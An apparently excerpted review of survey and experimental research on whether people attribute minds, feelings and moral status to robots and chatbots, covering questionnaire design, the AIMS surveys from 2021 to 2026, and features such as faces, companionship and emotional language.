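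The questionnaire is partly circular when used in research on robots. Some of its items are about machines, so people who think robots are conscious score higher because of that belief. If high scorers then see more mind in a robot, the researcher has partly measured the same belief twice. Even so, the scores predict rather little. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a study of robot pets, they accounted for about 6% of the variation in how alive people thought the robots were.

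It also measures considered opinions about whether things have minds, which may have little to do with everyday habits. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* contrasts it with a later questionnaire about people's intuitive thoughts, which includes an item about wondering whether a computer "deliberately runs more slowly" after its owner has shouted at it. A person may often have that thought and still rate the average computer zero for having a mind of its own.

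### Are lonely people more likely to see minds in machines?

Epley and colleagues had earlier proposed that people who lack human company make up for it by finding humanlike company elsewhere. *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008) reported, across three studies, that lonelier people anthropomorphised gadgets more, and that briefly making people feel lonely had similar effects on how they thought about pets and religious beings. People could rate one of the gadgets, an alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper, for qualities such as free will.

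The finding became influential and at first held up. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* found the same link between loneliness and anthropomorphism among 178 people. It also found that people anthropomorphised less after a reminder of someone close to them.

A much bigger study of 885 American online workers, *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024), found "weak-to-no" support for the link. Reviewers had approved the plan before the researchers collected any data, which kept the researchers from choosing an analysis to suit the results. Perceived control did predict anthropomorphism, with people seeing less of a mind in gadgets they thought they could control.

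The replication might have missed a real link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. Most people gave the gadgets very low ratings, which left little variation for loneliness to explain, and the different measures of anthropomorphism were only weakly related to one another. The gadgets also dated from 2008. The researchers' *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750* calls this a dilemma, because critics can blame the old materials if a replication keeps them and the new ones if it replaces them. The researchers also did not repeat the experiments that had made people feel lonely. Other researchers had already got mixed results with those experiments, according to an editor's assessment of the replication, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Chambers, 2024).

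This evidence does not support the assumption that the people who said a robot could feel were mostly lonely. The loneliness studies provide little evidence on that question because they looked at whether people saw minds in gadgets, pets and gods, and a person may think an alarm clock has a will of its own without thinking it can suffer.

### Do the answers differ between countries?

Comparisons of anthropomorphism across countries have produced no clear pattern. *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades* gave a nine-item version of the 2010 questionnaire to about 100 people in each of Germany, Canada and Denmark. The Germans averaged 38 out of 90, the Canadians 34 and the Danes 33. Nationality accounted for about 4% of the variation, so two people from the same country usually differed by more than the national averages did.

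*(Hu)man-Like Robots* used five items and reported a lower average for its German sample than for an English-speaking one (9.4 against 11.6). The difference was not statistically significant, but with 41 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large one. The two studies used different items and different kinds of people, and translation adds another uncertainty.

These samples are also all from Western countries. The strongest early evidence from beyond the West is Haslam's study, in which people in Australia, China and Italy all said that robots chiefly lack emotions and desires. This supports a common ranking of humans above robots, but it does not show that the same share of people in each country thought robots felt nothing. The surveys of robot rights and sentient AI were mostly American.

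### What the word "sentient" adds

In 2023 the AIMS researchers ran two surveys of separate national samples. One had statements about "sentient robots/AIs" and the other had the same statements about "robots/AIs". These are the shares of people with an opinion who agreed:

| Statement, in shortened form | All AIs | Sentient AIs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% | 18.9 |
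| Torturing them is wrong | 60.7% | 76.4% | 15.7 |
| Re-programming them without their consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% | 15.5 |
| They deserve respect | 55.7% | 71.1% | 15.4 |
| I support giving them legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% | 10.9 |
| They deserve to be in the moral circle | 36.2% | 44.6% | 8.4 |
| I support campaigns against their exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% | 2.8 |

The word "sentient" made a substantial difference to most answers, as we would expect if people think that feeling matters morally. It is more surprising that, without the word, three in five people with an opinion still said that torturing AIs is wrong, although only about a fifth of respondents thought any existing AI was sentient. The word "torture" may have led some people to imagine an AI that could suffer. Others may have been condemning the torturer, as people seem to have done when they read about George.

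The difference was smallest for the statement about exploitation, where it could be due to chance. There is no obvious reason for that result to differ from the others, since "exploitation" doesn't imply a victim any more strongly than "torture" does.

Respondents were not randomly assigned to the two versions, so the comparison is not a proper experiment. The survey about AIs in general took place slightly later, from May to July, and had more questions about dangers to humans. Support for a ban on developing sentience in AIs was 61.5% in the first survey and 69.5% in the second, although both used the same statement. The 8-point difference could be due to the surrounding questions, the later date or chance.

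But the second sample does not seem to have been less sympathetic to machines in general. In that survey, 29.8% agreed that the welfare of AIs is one of today's most important social issues, compared with 30.3% in 2021, and answers to the statement had not changed significantly by the first 2023 survey. Most of the 15-point differences are therefore probably due to the word and its definition, which mentioned happiness and suffering and appeared on every page that used the word.

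In the 2021 AIMS survey, 74.9% of respondents thought sentient AIs deserve respect, but that share would probably have been much lower if the question had said only "robots/AIs". For the same reason, a difference between an AIMS figure and one from a survey about "robots" doesn't show that opinion changed.

#### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

People also tend to agree with statements they are shown. To check for this, Anthis and colleagues included two opposite statements in their second 2023 survey. Of people with an opinion, 71.0% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow AI development, and 36.7% agreed that they opposed it. These shares add up to 107.7%, so if the same people had opinions on both statements, at least 7.7% of them agreed with both.

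Nearly all of the AIMS statements about the treatment of AIs were worded in the machines' favour, so any tendency of respondents to agree with statements regardless of content would have raised most of the results on moral concern. It would have had less effect on how the statements ranked by level of agreement, unless some are easier to agree with unthinkingly than others.

### When will machines be sentient?

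The 2021 AIMS survey shows how far the form of a question can change the answer. The researchers raised the prospect of sentient machines in three ways:

- **Yes or no.** When the question was whether machines could ever be sentient, people were split between "yes", "no" and "not sure".
- **Likelihood.** When they had to say how likely machines were to be sentient within 100 years, most thought it likely.
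- **Number of years.** When they had to guess how many years it would take, most of those whose answers counted said 20 or fewer.

For the last result, Pauketat and colleagues excluded everyone who said that machines would never be sentient, and counted those who said that some already were as answering zero. Respondents also had no way to say that they were unsure.

The 2023 survey repeated the questions, and the responses were inconsistent. On the yes-or-no question, 38.2% said machines could be sentient, 38.0% were not sure and 23.8% said they never could. On the question about years, only 10.0% chose "never", 20.0% said AI was already sentient, and the rest gave a number. So at least half the respondents gave a number of years or said AI was already sentient, though they had not answered "yes" when asked whether machines could be.

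The question began "If you had to guess", so people could give a date for something that may never happen without contradicting themselves. The published median of five years therefore describes guesses, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the typical American expects sentient machines in five years. Counting "already" answers as zero lowered the median a good deal, since it was ten years among people who put the event in the future. Leaving out the "never" answers mattered less, because they were only a tenth of the total.

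### Opinions formed on the spot

Someone who has never wondered whether a robot can feel may give an answer because a researcher has asked for one. One sign of this is that well over a third of the national sample chose "not sure" when it was offered. When it wasn't, most of them must have picked another answer.

Researchers then have to decide how to count undecided respondents. Pauketat and colleagues treated the people who chose "no opinion" in 2021 in two ways. They left these respondents out of the percentages, which amounts to assuming they would have divided like everyone else. In the averaged scores for topics such as the treatment of sentient AIs, they placed them at the midpoint, as if they were neutral. Neither assumption fits a person who has not thought about the matter at all.

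Some opinions about machine minds are stable, at least over a few minutes. In a pilot study reported in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish speakers whether robots could in principle have thoughts and intentions, then asked again after the participants had considered 15 claims, such as that thinking requires a nervous system. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer both times. However, people like to appear consistent, so a second interview some weeks later would be a harder test. The questions were also about thoughts, and people may have firmer views about whether machines think than about whether they feel.

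It did show that the option to be unsure matters, and so does the distinction between present and future machines:

| | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| They have, or can have, thoughts and intentions | 5% | 18% |
| They lack them, or cannot have them | 71% | 52% |
| I don't know | 24% | 30% |

Simply asking whether robots can think would have combined the two columns and forced about a quarter of these people to take a side.

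#### Questions that researchers chose in advance

Researchers have mostly written their own lists of mental capacities. Galvez and Hanono (2024) looked for questionnaires that measure whether people attribute mental states to humanoid robots. They examined 501 papers, included only 11 in their review, and concluded that the field had no standard instrument. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about "mind" because one list has more items about emotions and the other more about planning.

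A ready-made list also makes people judge capacities they may never have considered. Researchers can avoid this by letting people describe a robot in their own words and counting the mental terms, as in the study of AIBO owners' forum posts. But then the researchers have to work out whether the owners meant what they wrote.

### Literal and figurative answers

People often describe machines in mental terms without believing the machines have minds. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, give the example of Donald Duck angrily chasing two chipmunks who are stealing his popcorn. Viewers know a drawing has no mental states, but they still explain the chase by his anger. Similarly, someone can say a robot vacuum cleaner "wants" to get back to its charger because that is the quickest way to predict where it will go.

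Using mental words for a robot is different from thinking it has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke argue that direct questions fail to distinguish the two. If a questionnaire includes the item "The robot wants to recharge", one person may agree because the description is useful. Another person who would say the same thing at home may disagree because she reads the item as a claim about what is going on inside the machine. The ratings don't show how each respondent read the item.

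This may help explain why the research has produced conflicting results. *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 studies from several disciplines. Overall, people attributed mental states most readily to humans, less readily to robots and least readily to computers. But findings based on what people said sometimes conflicted with findings based on their behaviour and brain activity. When a person denies on a questionnaire that a robot has a mind, then treats it as if it had one, the answer may be literal and the behaviour figurative. The account of robots as depictions makes a similar point about pity.

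Figurative readings may also have widened the gap between agency and experience in surveys of mind perception. "Memory", one of the strongest agency items in the Harvard survey, is the ordinary name for a part of a computer, and people say that a navigation app "plans" a route. Pain has no such technical sense, so a respondent who agrees that a robot feels pain must mean something closer to what she would mean about a person. If so, some of the agency that people attributed to robots did not reflect a belief about minds. Nobody seems to have tested this by telling respondents which reading to use.

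### Rewriting a question

Several of these problems occur in the robot item from the 2010 questionnaire, "To what extent does the average robot have consciousness?" The AIMS survey included it too, and the average answer in 2023 was 3.2 out of 10.

The 3.2 has no clear meaning, because respondents may have pictured different robots and understood "consciousness" in different ways. The words "to what extent" imply that robots have at least some consciousness. Someone who chose 3 may have meant that robots have a little consciousness or that there is a 30% chance they have any, or may have had no idea and not wanted to sound too certain.

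A better version might read:

> Think of the robot vacuum cleaners that people can buy today. Some people say, as a figure of speech, that these machines "hate" getting stuck. When one gets stuck, do you think it really feels anything unpleasant? (Yes / No / I don't know)

Everyone would now be judging the same kind of machine, as it exists today. "Feels anything unpleasant" is ordinary English and comes close to the part of sentience that matters for whether someone can wrong the machine. People who talk about their vacuum cleaner as if it had moods can answer no without feeling they have contradicted themselves. The choice between yes and no also avoids a difficulty that Thellman and colleagues see in numerical scales, which treat having a mind as a matter of degree. "I don't know" lets undecided people answer honestly, and asking respondents whether they had ever thought about the question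 before would help identify opinions formed on the spot.

The new version covers much less than the old one, so researchers would have to repeat it for other machines and other feelings, and ask separately whether any machine could ever feel. The word "really" and the remark about figures of speech may also push people toward "no". Researchers could measure any such effect by leaving both out for a randomly chosen half of the respondents.

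## Which features raised a machine's ratings, and do chatbots have them?

In early studies, people saw more feeling in a machine, or more reason not to harm it, when it had a humanlike face, kept people company or expressed emotions. Most chatbots have no face or body, but they can talk about almost anything, and developers can train them to express emotions or to deny having any. People might therefore see less feeling in a chatbot, or less reason not to harm it, than the early findings suggest, because it lacks a face and body. Or they might see more, because it talks so well.

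### Faces and bodies

In *Robots with Display Screens*, Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013) had 30 people meet a wheeled healthcare robot three times. Each time, the robot helped them take their blood pressure, once with a humanlike face on its screen, once with a silver face that had blank holes for eyes, and once with only the words "healthcare robot". People attributed more agency and experience to the robot with either face than to the robot without one. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how alive it seemed, the robot averaged 41 with the humanlike face, 31 with the silver face and 20 with no face.

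The screen probably explains the differences, since the robot did the same job every time. But each person saw all three versions and knew the researchers were studying which one people preferred. Someone who notices that only the screen has changed may give it more weight than they would in ordinary life.

A typical chatbot is most like the faceless version of the robot, which one participant described as "in some ways more honest because there isn't a face". If faces have the same effect on chatbots, people should see less agency and experience in a plain text window than in a robot with a face.

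A body without a face seems to add little to a machine's ratings. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* reports that the humanlike robots Sophia and Atlas scored highest in the 2022 survey by Jacobs and two colleagues. The Roomba scored lowest on experience, and Beam, a video-calling machine, scored lowest on agency. Siri and Alexa must therefore have scored above the Roomba on experience and above Beam on agency, although they have no bodies. Lima's survey of eleven rights also found no difference in support between "robots" and "AIs".

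#### Why a machine that feels may unsettle people

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until a robot looks almost human and becomes unnerving. He called this dip in liking the uncanny valley. *Feeling robots and human zombies* tests whether such robots are unnerving because they seem to have feelings.

Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner showed people a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its humanlike face, and others saw it from behind, with its wiring exposed. On scales from 1 to 5, people who saw the face reported more unease (1.77 against 1.32) and attributed more experience to the robot (1.71 against 1.30), but not more agency. Broadbent and colleagues object that the viewing angle may explain this difference. The effect was also small, and all four averages were below 2, so most people were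 barely uneasy and saw hardly any feeling in Kaspar.

A second experiment removed the face altogether. Forty-five people read about the "Delta-Cray supercomputer", and unease depended heavily on the description:

| What people read about the computer | Average unease (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Can feel hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |
| Can plan ahead and control itself | 1.36 |
| Like a normal computer, but much more powerful | 1.22 |

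In a third experiment, a man who could not feel anything unsettled people more than one who could not plan. Gray and Wegner concluded that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and are uneasy when either expectation is wrong. They suggested that a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions might unnerve people too.

The supercomputer is closer to a chatbot than Kaspar is, but the questionnaire stated as a fact that the computer had feelings. People accepted this, rating its experience at 4.53 out of 5. A chatbot's users see only emotional words on a screen, which they may not believe.

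Broadbent's experiment also gives the theory little support. People who saw more experience in the healthcare robot did not find its face eerier. At least when the robot had the humanlike face, people who found it eerier also saw it as less sociable, likeable and trustworthy. Thirty people are too few to rule out a modest link between eeriness and perceived experience. Still, an agreeable chatbot that talks about its feelings might not unsettle people much.

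People who find a machine disturbing would not necessarily care less about it. A machine that seems to suffer could disturb them for the same reason that it would be wrong to hurt it.

### Companions and tools

A machine's job can affect how much feeling people see in it. In Wang and Krumhuber's *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function* (2018), 151 people in London read short descriptions of robots. One group read about robots with social jobs, such as keeping lonely people company, another read about robots with commercial jobs, such as sales, and a third read descriptions that didn't mention jobs.

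| Robots' job | Emotion (0 to 100) | Cognition (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| Commercial | 13.5 | 68.5 |
| None mentioned | 11.6 | 64.6 |

Giving a machine a social job roughly doubled its ratings for emotion but did not significantly change its ratings for cognition, which covered self-control, analytical thinking and rationality. The effect on emotion appeared in three further studies.

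In the last of these, 110 people imagined an electromagnetic shock from which they could save three of four robots. They rated how willing they were to sacrifice each one, from 0 to 7. The averages were 2.95 for a robot of high social value, 3.60 for one of high economic value, and about 5.5 for those of low social or low economic value.

How valuable the robot was thus mattered much more than what kind of value it had. People protect valuable property whether or not it can feel, so most of this difference is weak evidence about moral patiency. The smaller gap between the two valuable robots is better evidence, because people also expected the social one to feel more pain and sadness. But some may have wanted to spare it for the sake of the lonely people it would help.

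Chatbots can have either role, since the same program may write code for one person and comfort another. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) directly tests the effect of the role. The researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video, and asked whether the models had mental capacities such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. People who saw the models presented as companions attributed more of these capacities to them.

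The early finding about social roles therefore seems to hold for chatbots, at least in the short term.

### Voice and language

In four experiments published in 2016, the psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley found that people were more likely to think a human had written a text when they heard someone speak the words than when they read them. Neither a silent video of the speaker with subtitles nor a voice that lacked natural changes in pace and intonation had this effect.

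These experiments tested whether people mistake a machine for a human, which is different from believing that a known machine can feel. Someone may find a chatbot's voice entirely lifelike and still be sure that the chatbot feels nothing. If the results apply to feeling, text-only chatbots should get lower ratings than chatbots that speak with natural intonation. Siri and Alexa spoke more flatly when many of the early surveys took place, so their voices would have raised their ratings less.

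#### ELIZA

Text alone can be enough to engage people. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that people used by typing. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords, changed "my" to "your", and fitted part of the person's sentence into a ready-made reply. If someone mentioned their mother, ELIZA might ask about their family. When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "please go on".

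Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In a 1976 book, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room. He was shocked that such a simple program could cause what he called "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

This alarming conclusion rested on a few anecdotes. The secretary may just have wanted privacy, since her employer could read what she typed. When Weizenbaum proposed recording conversations with ELIZA, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. That shows they had confided in the program, but not that they thought it could feel, since people also confide in diaries. Weizenbaum did not report asking users whether ELIZA could feel.

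By contrast, the MIT computer users whom Neisser studied in the same decade rarely saw anything human in the machine. This may be because they were presumably using the computer for work, while ELIZA's users were talking about themselves. Chatbots are suited to both, and can respond to what a person says far better than ELIZA could.

### Eleven features at once

Most early experiments changed one feature of a machine, such as its face, and left people to guess at the others. A person who sees a human face may assume that the robot also talks and has emotions. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) used a conjoint experiment to separate these effects. People chose between descriptions that varied at random in several features, and the researchers calculated how much each feature affected the choices.

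The 1,163 American participants, recruited through Prolific, saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings" and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. In one pair, the first being had a robot-like body, cooperated with humans to a great extent and was the subject of scientific experiments. The second had a human-like body, cooperated only somewhat and provided companionship. Each participant saw seven of the eleven features.

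The next table compares the highest level of each feature with the lowest, except where noted. The last column is about whether chatbots have the feature.

| Feature | Increase in chance of being chosen (percentage points) | Do chatbots have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 | They seem to when they refuse harmful requests |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 | Depends on their training |
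| Recognises emotions | 18.4 | Yes, in what people write |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 | Usually |
| Human-like body, compared with none | 15.9 | No |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 | Not in ordinary use |
| Provides companionship, compared with entertainment | 11.5 | Some do |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 | Yes |
| Acts without human control | 10.6 | Increasingly |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 | Yes |
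| Great intelligence, compared with some | 8.4 | Yes, at many tasks |

The increase for moral judgement, for example, means that participants chose beings that acted on moral judgements to a great extent about 62% of the time, and beings that did not do so at all about 38% of the time. The other increases can be read in the same way.

Chatbots have most of the features in the table. They lack a human-like body, but so did most of the robots in early surveys. Compared with no body, a robot-like body raised the chance of being chosen by only 6.6 points, less than fluent language did. An earlier draft of the study, *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, reports that the effects did not depend on one another, so emotion mattered about as much without a body as with one. This suggests people might care more about an emotional chatbot than about an unemotional robot.

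#### When did people answer?

The article appeared in 2024 and gives no date for its data. On 26 November 2021, *2021 End of Year Summary* (Ladak, 2021) listed the experiment among the Sentience Institute's research in progress. The published article replaced the draft's example of an advanced language model, GPT-3, with ChatGPT. The participants therefore probably answered in late 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT's release. If so, very few of them had used a capable chatbot when they judged how much language mattered.

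#### Why moral judgement came first

The view that moral patiency depends on experience predicts the strong effect of emotional expression. It does not predict that moral judgement would matter as much, since the 2007 Harvard survey counted morality as part of agency rather than experience. It predicts a larger effect than was found for avoiding damage, the behaviour that most directly suggests pain.

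The researchers interpreted the same data in two ways. In the draft, they argue that people care about machines that seem human in behaviour and appearance as well as in mind. In the published article, they emphasise that people see AI as a threat and grant it moral consideration if it seems to mean well. Both explanations fit the results, and the experiment could not show which was right. The difference matters for chatbots because, if people mainly want reassurance that an AI means well, a friendly chatbot could lose their concern by lying to them or working against them, even if it seemed no less human.

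The choices can be used to rank machines by their features, but they don't show how much people cared or whether they thought any machine could be wronged. Participants had to pick one being from each pair even if they thought harming a machine is never wrong, and the draft reports that people with that view chose much as everyone else did.

The descriptions also stated each feature as fact. Participants read that a being "expresses emotions" to a great extent, whereas someone who sees a chatbot write that it is sad may wonder whether a company made it say so. The draft reported no sign that very humanlike bodies or strong emotions reduced moral concern, as the uncanny valley might suggest they would. But reading a line in a table is unlikely to make anyone uneasy.

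### What early respondents rarely met

#### Open-ended conversation

Early survey respondents had rarely spoken with a machine that could follow a conversation. In *Do You Mind?*, Scott, Neumann and colleagues (2023) came close to testing reactions to such a machine by showing 100 people short videos of GPT-3, Alexa and a robot vacuum cleaner. The conference that published the study took submissions in September 2022, so the answers almost certainly predate ChatGPT.

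Many participants saw some degree of consciousness in all three machines, including the vacuum cleaner, which cannot talk, so this result does not show that language made the difference. Some people may have used "conscious" to mean aware of obstacles or responsive to commands. Scott and colleagues describe tensions in participants' explanations between denial and speculation, thinking and feeling, and rigidity and spontaneity. For instance, a person might take an unexpected answer as a sign of consciousness and then remember that the machine follows a program.

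In 2023 Jacobs and colleagues had people rate ChatGPT's agency and experience before and after reading three short prompts with its answers. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* reports that both ratings rose and that people gave ChatGPT more agency than experience.

This is the most direct evidence here that a chatbot's language raises ratings. It also suggests that survey respondents who know ChatGPT only by name will rate it lower than those who have seen what it can do. But part of the rise may have come from rating the same thing twice, unless a comparison group also rated it twice without reading the answers. Reading three answers is also much less than having a conversation, in which the chatbot responds to what people have just said about themselves.

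#### Regular personal use

Most early respondents judged a machine after reading a few sentences, seeing a photograph or at most meeting it briefly, whereas a chatbot's user may talk to it every day for months. In *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems*, Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, predicts that people will come to see an AI as "a creature and not just an object" once it can stay in character and interact with them over a long period. He also expects humanlike looks and lasting memory to increase moral concern.

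Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, already fit this prediction. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which users felt guilty about causing their Replika's "death" by deleting the app, or about giving it too little emotional support. These people had chosen a companion app and grown attached to it, so we can infer little from them about people who use a chatbot for spreadsheets.

*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) had 123 people judge 99 passages written by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model. Those who used chatbots more often, or knew more about language models, thought the AI was more likely to be conscious. Regular use may have made them think so, but people who find chatbots lifelike may also choose to use them more. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to use a chatbot for several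 months and measure their beliefs before and after.

#### Statements about its own feelings

Robots in early experiments sometimes said they were afraid or upset, but an experimenter had written the lines. Chatbots compose their own sentences, though developers use training to influence whether the chatbots claim or deny feelings. Different chatbots may give opposite answers when asked whether they suffer, and the answers may change with the next version.

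Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models* describes a 2026 study of training that either elicits or suppresses claims of self-awareness. When the researchers removed the restraint that kept models from claiming consciousness, the models also became more likely to express belief in vampires, karma and ghosts. A chatbot's claim to have feelings can therefore be part of a wider change in what it asserts, and users can't easily tell whether it is.

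Emotional language seems to raise ratings. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, people saw the AI as more conscious in passages where it reflected on its own thinking or expressed its own emotions, and less conscious in passages that emphasised knowledge. The passages came from real conversations and differed in many ways at once, so the study cannot show exactly how much each feature contributed. The result still agrees with the conjoint experiment, in which expressing emotions had one of the two largest effects.

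Even a denial could make a chatbot seem more conscious. A chatbot that carefully explains why it probably lacks consciousness is reflecting on its own nature, and such reflection made the passages seem more conscious. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), which quotes a chatbot's denial, cites research on whether stating that AI lacks consciousness makes it seem more human. Users may also discount a denial because they suspect the company requires it. Short, flat denials might lower ratings more than thoughtful ones, and an experiment could easily compare the two.

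A chatbot can also argue about the moral status of machines in general. *Can AI persuade us that it deserves moral…* reports on a study in which 400 Americans from a nationally representative sample discussed hypothetical digital humans with a language model. At first, participants valued digital humans much less than chimpanzees. After four rounds of conversation in which the model defended digital humans' sentience and moral status, participants valued them significantly more, by 0.59 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

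The participants changed their minds about imaginary beings that resemble people, not about the chatbot they were talking to, and the study does not show how long the change lasted. But no machine in the early surveys could have answered a sceptic's objections one by one, so opinions may now be easier to shift.

#### Long tasks done unaided

Many chatbots can now carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing a computer program, with little supervision. This should affect ratings of agency most. A person who sees a chatbot divide a job into steps, find a mistake and start again has better evidence of planning than anyone had for Kismet.

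The effect of autonomy on moral patiency is harder to predict. Autonomy raised moral concern in the conjoint experiment, and Lima's participants gave more support to rights for AIs labeled "fully autonomous". But in another study that Ladak and colleagues describe, people felt more negative about dealing with autonomous robots, partly because they saw the robots as a threat to jobs and human uniqueness. People might therefore respect a chatbot that does a person's work without help, resent it, or both.

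Doing useful work may also raise a robot's agency ratings less than we might expect. In Wang and Krumhuber's second study, participants rated robots of low economic value lower on cognition than other robots, but they rated robots of high economic value no higher than robots whose value wasn't stated. People seem to assume by default that a robot is good at its job.

### Why the early findings may still apply

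The best reason to expect similar ratings for chatbots is that even the features that raised ratings of experience left them low. Ratings of a companion robot's emotions averaged 26 out of 100, and Kaspar's face raised its experience rating only to 1.71 out of 5. Participants rated the supercomputer well above the midpoint, but only after reading in the questionnaire that it could feel. In a survey published in 2025, people rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

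Familiarity could also make chatbots seem more like tools. In the 1960s, Robert Lee expected contact with computers to reduce the public's unease about them, and later research found that people who felt in control of a gadget tended to see less of a mind in it. A regular user learns that a chatbot makes strange mistakes, gives a different answer when someone rephrases the question, and may forget yesterday's conversation. Shulman thinks such failures help explain why people care so little about current systems. If so, their concern should grow as the failures become rarer.

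People can also explain a chatbot's emotional language without supposing that it has emotions, because it learned to write from human text, which is full of people describing their feelings. Someone who knows this may find a chatbot's "I feel lonely" less convincing than a robot dog's whimper, even though the manufacturer designed the dog to whimper.

These arguments give more reason to expect stable ratings for experience than for agency, because what chatbots can do has changed far more than the evidence about whether they can feel.

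### Which way should each difference push?

The following predictions compare a chatbot with a typical machine from the early surveys, such as Kismet or a household robot, assuming everything else stays the same.

| Difference | Experience | Agency | Moral patiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No face or body | Down | Down | Down |
| Works as a companion | Up | Little change | Up |
| Converses fluently | Up slightly | Up | Up slightly |
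| Speaks with natural intonation | Up | Up | Up slightly |
| Cooperates and appears to make moral judgements | Up slightly | Up | Up |
| Expresses emotions | Up | Little change | Up |
| Denies having feelings | Probably down | Little change | Probably down |
| Does long tasks unaided | Little change | Up | Up or down |
| Is part of daily life | Up or down | Up or down | Up or down |

The predictions about companions and emotional language have the best support, since early studies and experiments with chatbots found effects in the same direction. The prediction about faces is based on studies of robots, and the one about moral judgement is based mostly on studies that used written descriptions.

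No single chatbot has all these features. An office assistant that writes code and denies having feelings should get higher ratings for agency than the early robots did, but similar ratings for experience. The early findings are least likely to hold for a companion chatbot that remembers its user, speaks in a warm voice and says it gets lonely. A survey that asks only about "chatbots" will average the two kinds, so the result will depend on which kind its respondents use.

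## What did people say when similar questions were put about chatbots?

Americans were no more likely in 2026 to think that an AI was sentient than in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. People rated chatbots much higher for thinking than for feeling, as they had with robots, and respondents to one survey thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. A widely reported finding that two-thirds of people see some consciousness in ChatGPT seems to contradict these results, mostly because of how researchers counted the answers.

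### One survey repeated from 2021 to 2026

The AIMS survey is the best evidence of change because the Sentience Institute asked national samples of Americans almost identical questions before and after ChatGPT's release. In April and May 2023, about five months after the release, 1,169 adults answered the second wave. In both waves, people rated the mental capacities of existing AIs from 0 to 100. The average rating rose from 33.7 to 36.5 for having feelings and from 62.7 to 67.1 for thinking analytically.

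Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 results from the two waves and found only nine statistically significant changes. In 2023 people saw more mind in existing AIs overall, and more capacity for analytical thinking. They also felt more threatened by AI and thought sentient AI was more likely within 100 years. The researchers do not mention feelings among the significant increases. People thus seem to have concluded from the first months of ChatGPT that AIs had become cleverer, but there is less sign that they thought AIs had begun to feel.

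The increase in perceived feeling did not last. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) covers waves in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and reports that ratings for emotions and feelings had fallen back to their 2021 levels by 2026, despite enormous growth in the use of AI. Three other results moved in different directions:

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
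|---|---|---|---|
| Some existing AI is sentient | 18% | 19–20% | 17% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 71% | 64% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 62% | 69% |

The first row includes everyone, and the other two exclude people with no opinion. The differences in the first row could all be due to chance, since a share of 18% in a sample of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of more than two points. The 2024 figure was also 17%. The fall in support for respect is much too large to be due to chance if the 2026 sample was about as big as the earlier ones. Support for welfare standards for sentient AIs also fell, from 59% to 51%.

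People's beliefs about existing machines therefore hardly changed, but their concern for sentient machines fell. How much people think machines can feel cannot explain the decline, because the statements about respect and welfare specify that the AIs are sentient.

Fear is one possible cause. The Sentience Institute found that Americans were significantly more worried in 2026 that AI would harm them, the country and future people. In its earlier surveys, people who felt more threatened by AI tended to show less moral concern for it. But that finding compares individuals at one time, so it does not establish that growing worry made the public less sympathetic.

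People may also have pictured a different machine. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 29% of Americans thought first of chatbots when they thought of AI, and 8% thought first of robots or science fiction. Someone who read about "sentient AIs" in 2021 was probably more likely to think of a film character, while someone in 2026 may have thought of the program that drafts her emails. Pew had not asked the question before, so there is no earlier figure to compare. If people's idea of AI did change, the steady 17% or 18% who believe in a sentient AI may have had different machines in mind in different years.

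Another apparent change may come partly from the questionnaire. The median guess for how long AIs would take to become sentient fell from ten years in 2021 to five in 2023, although the difference was not statistically significant. In 2021 respondents had to enter 0 for "never" and −1 for "already", and in 2023 the researchers swapped the two codes. Since 0 is the natural answer for something that has already happened, some people in 2021 may have entered it to mean that AIs were already sentient. The researchers would have counted them as "never" and left them out of the median, which would have made the 2021 figure too high.

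### Language models and AIs in general

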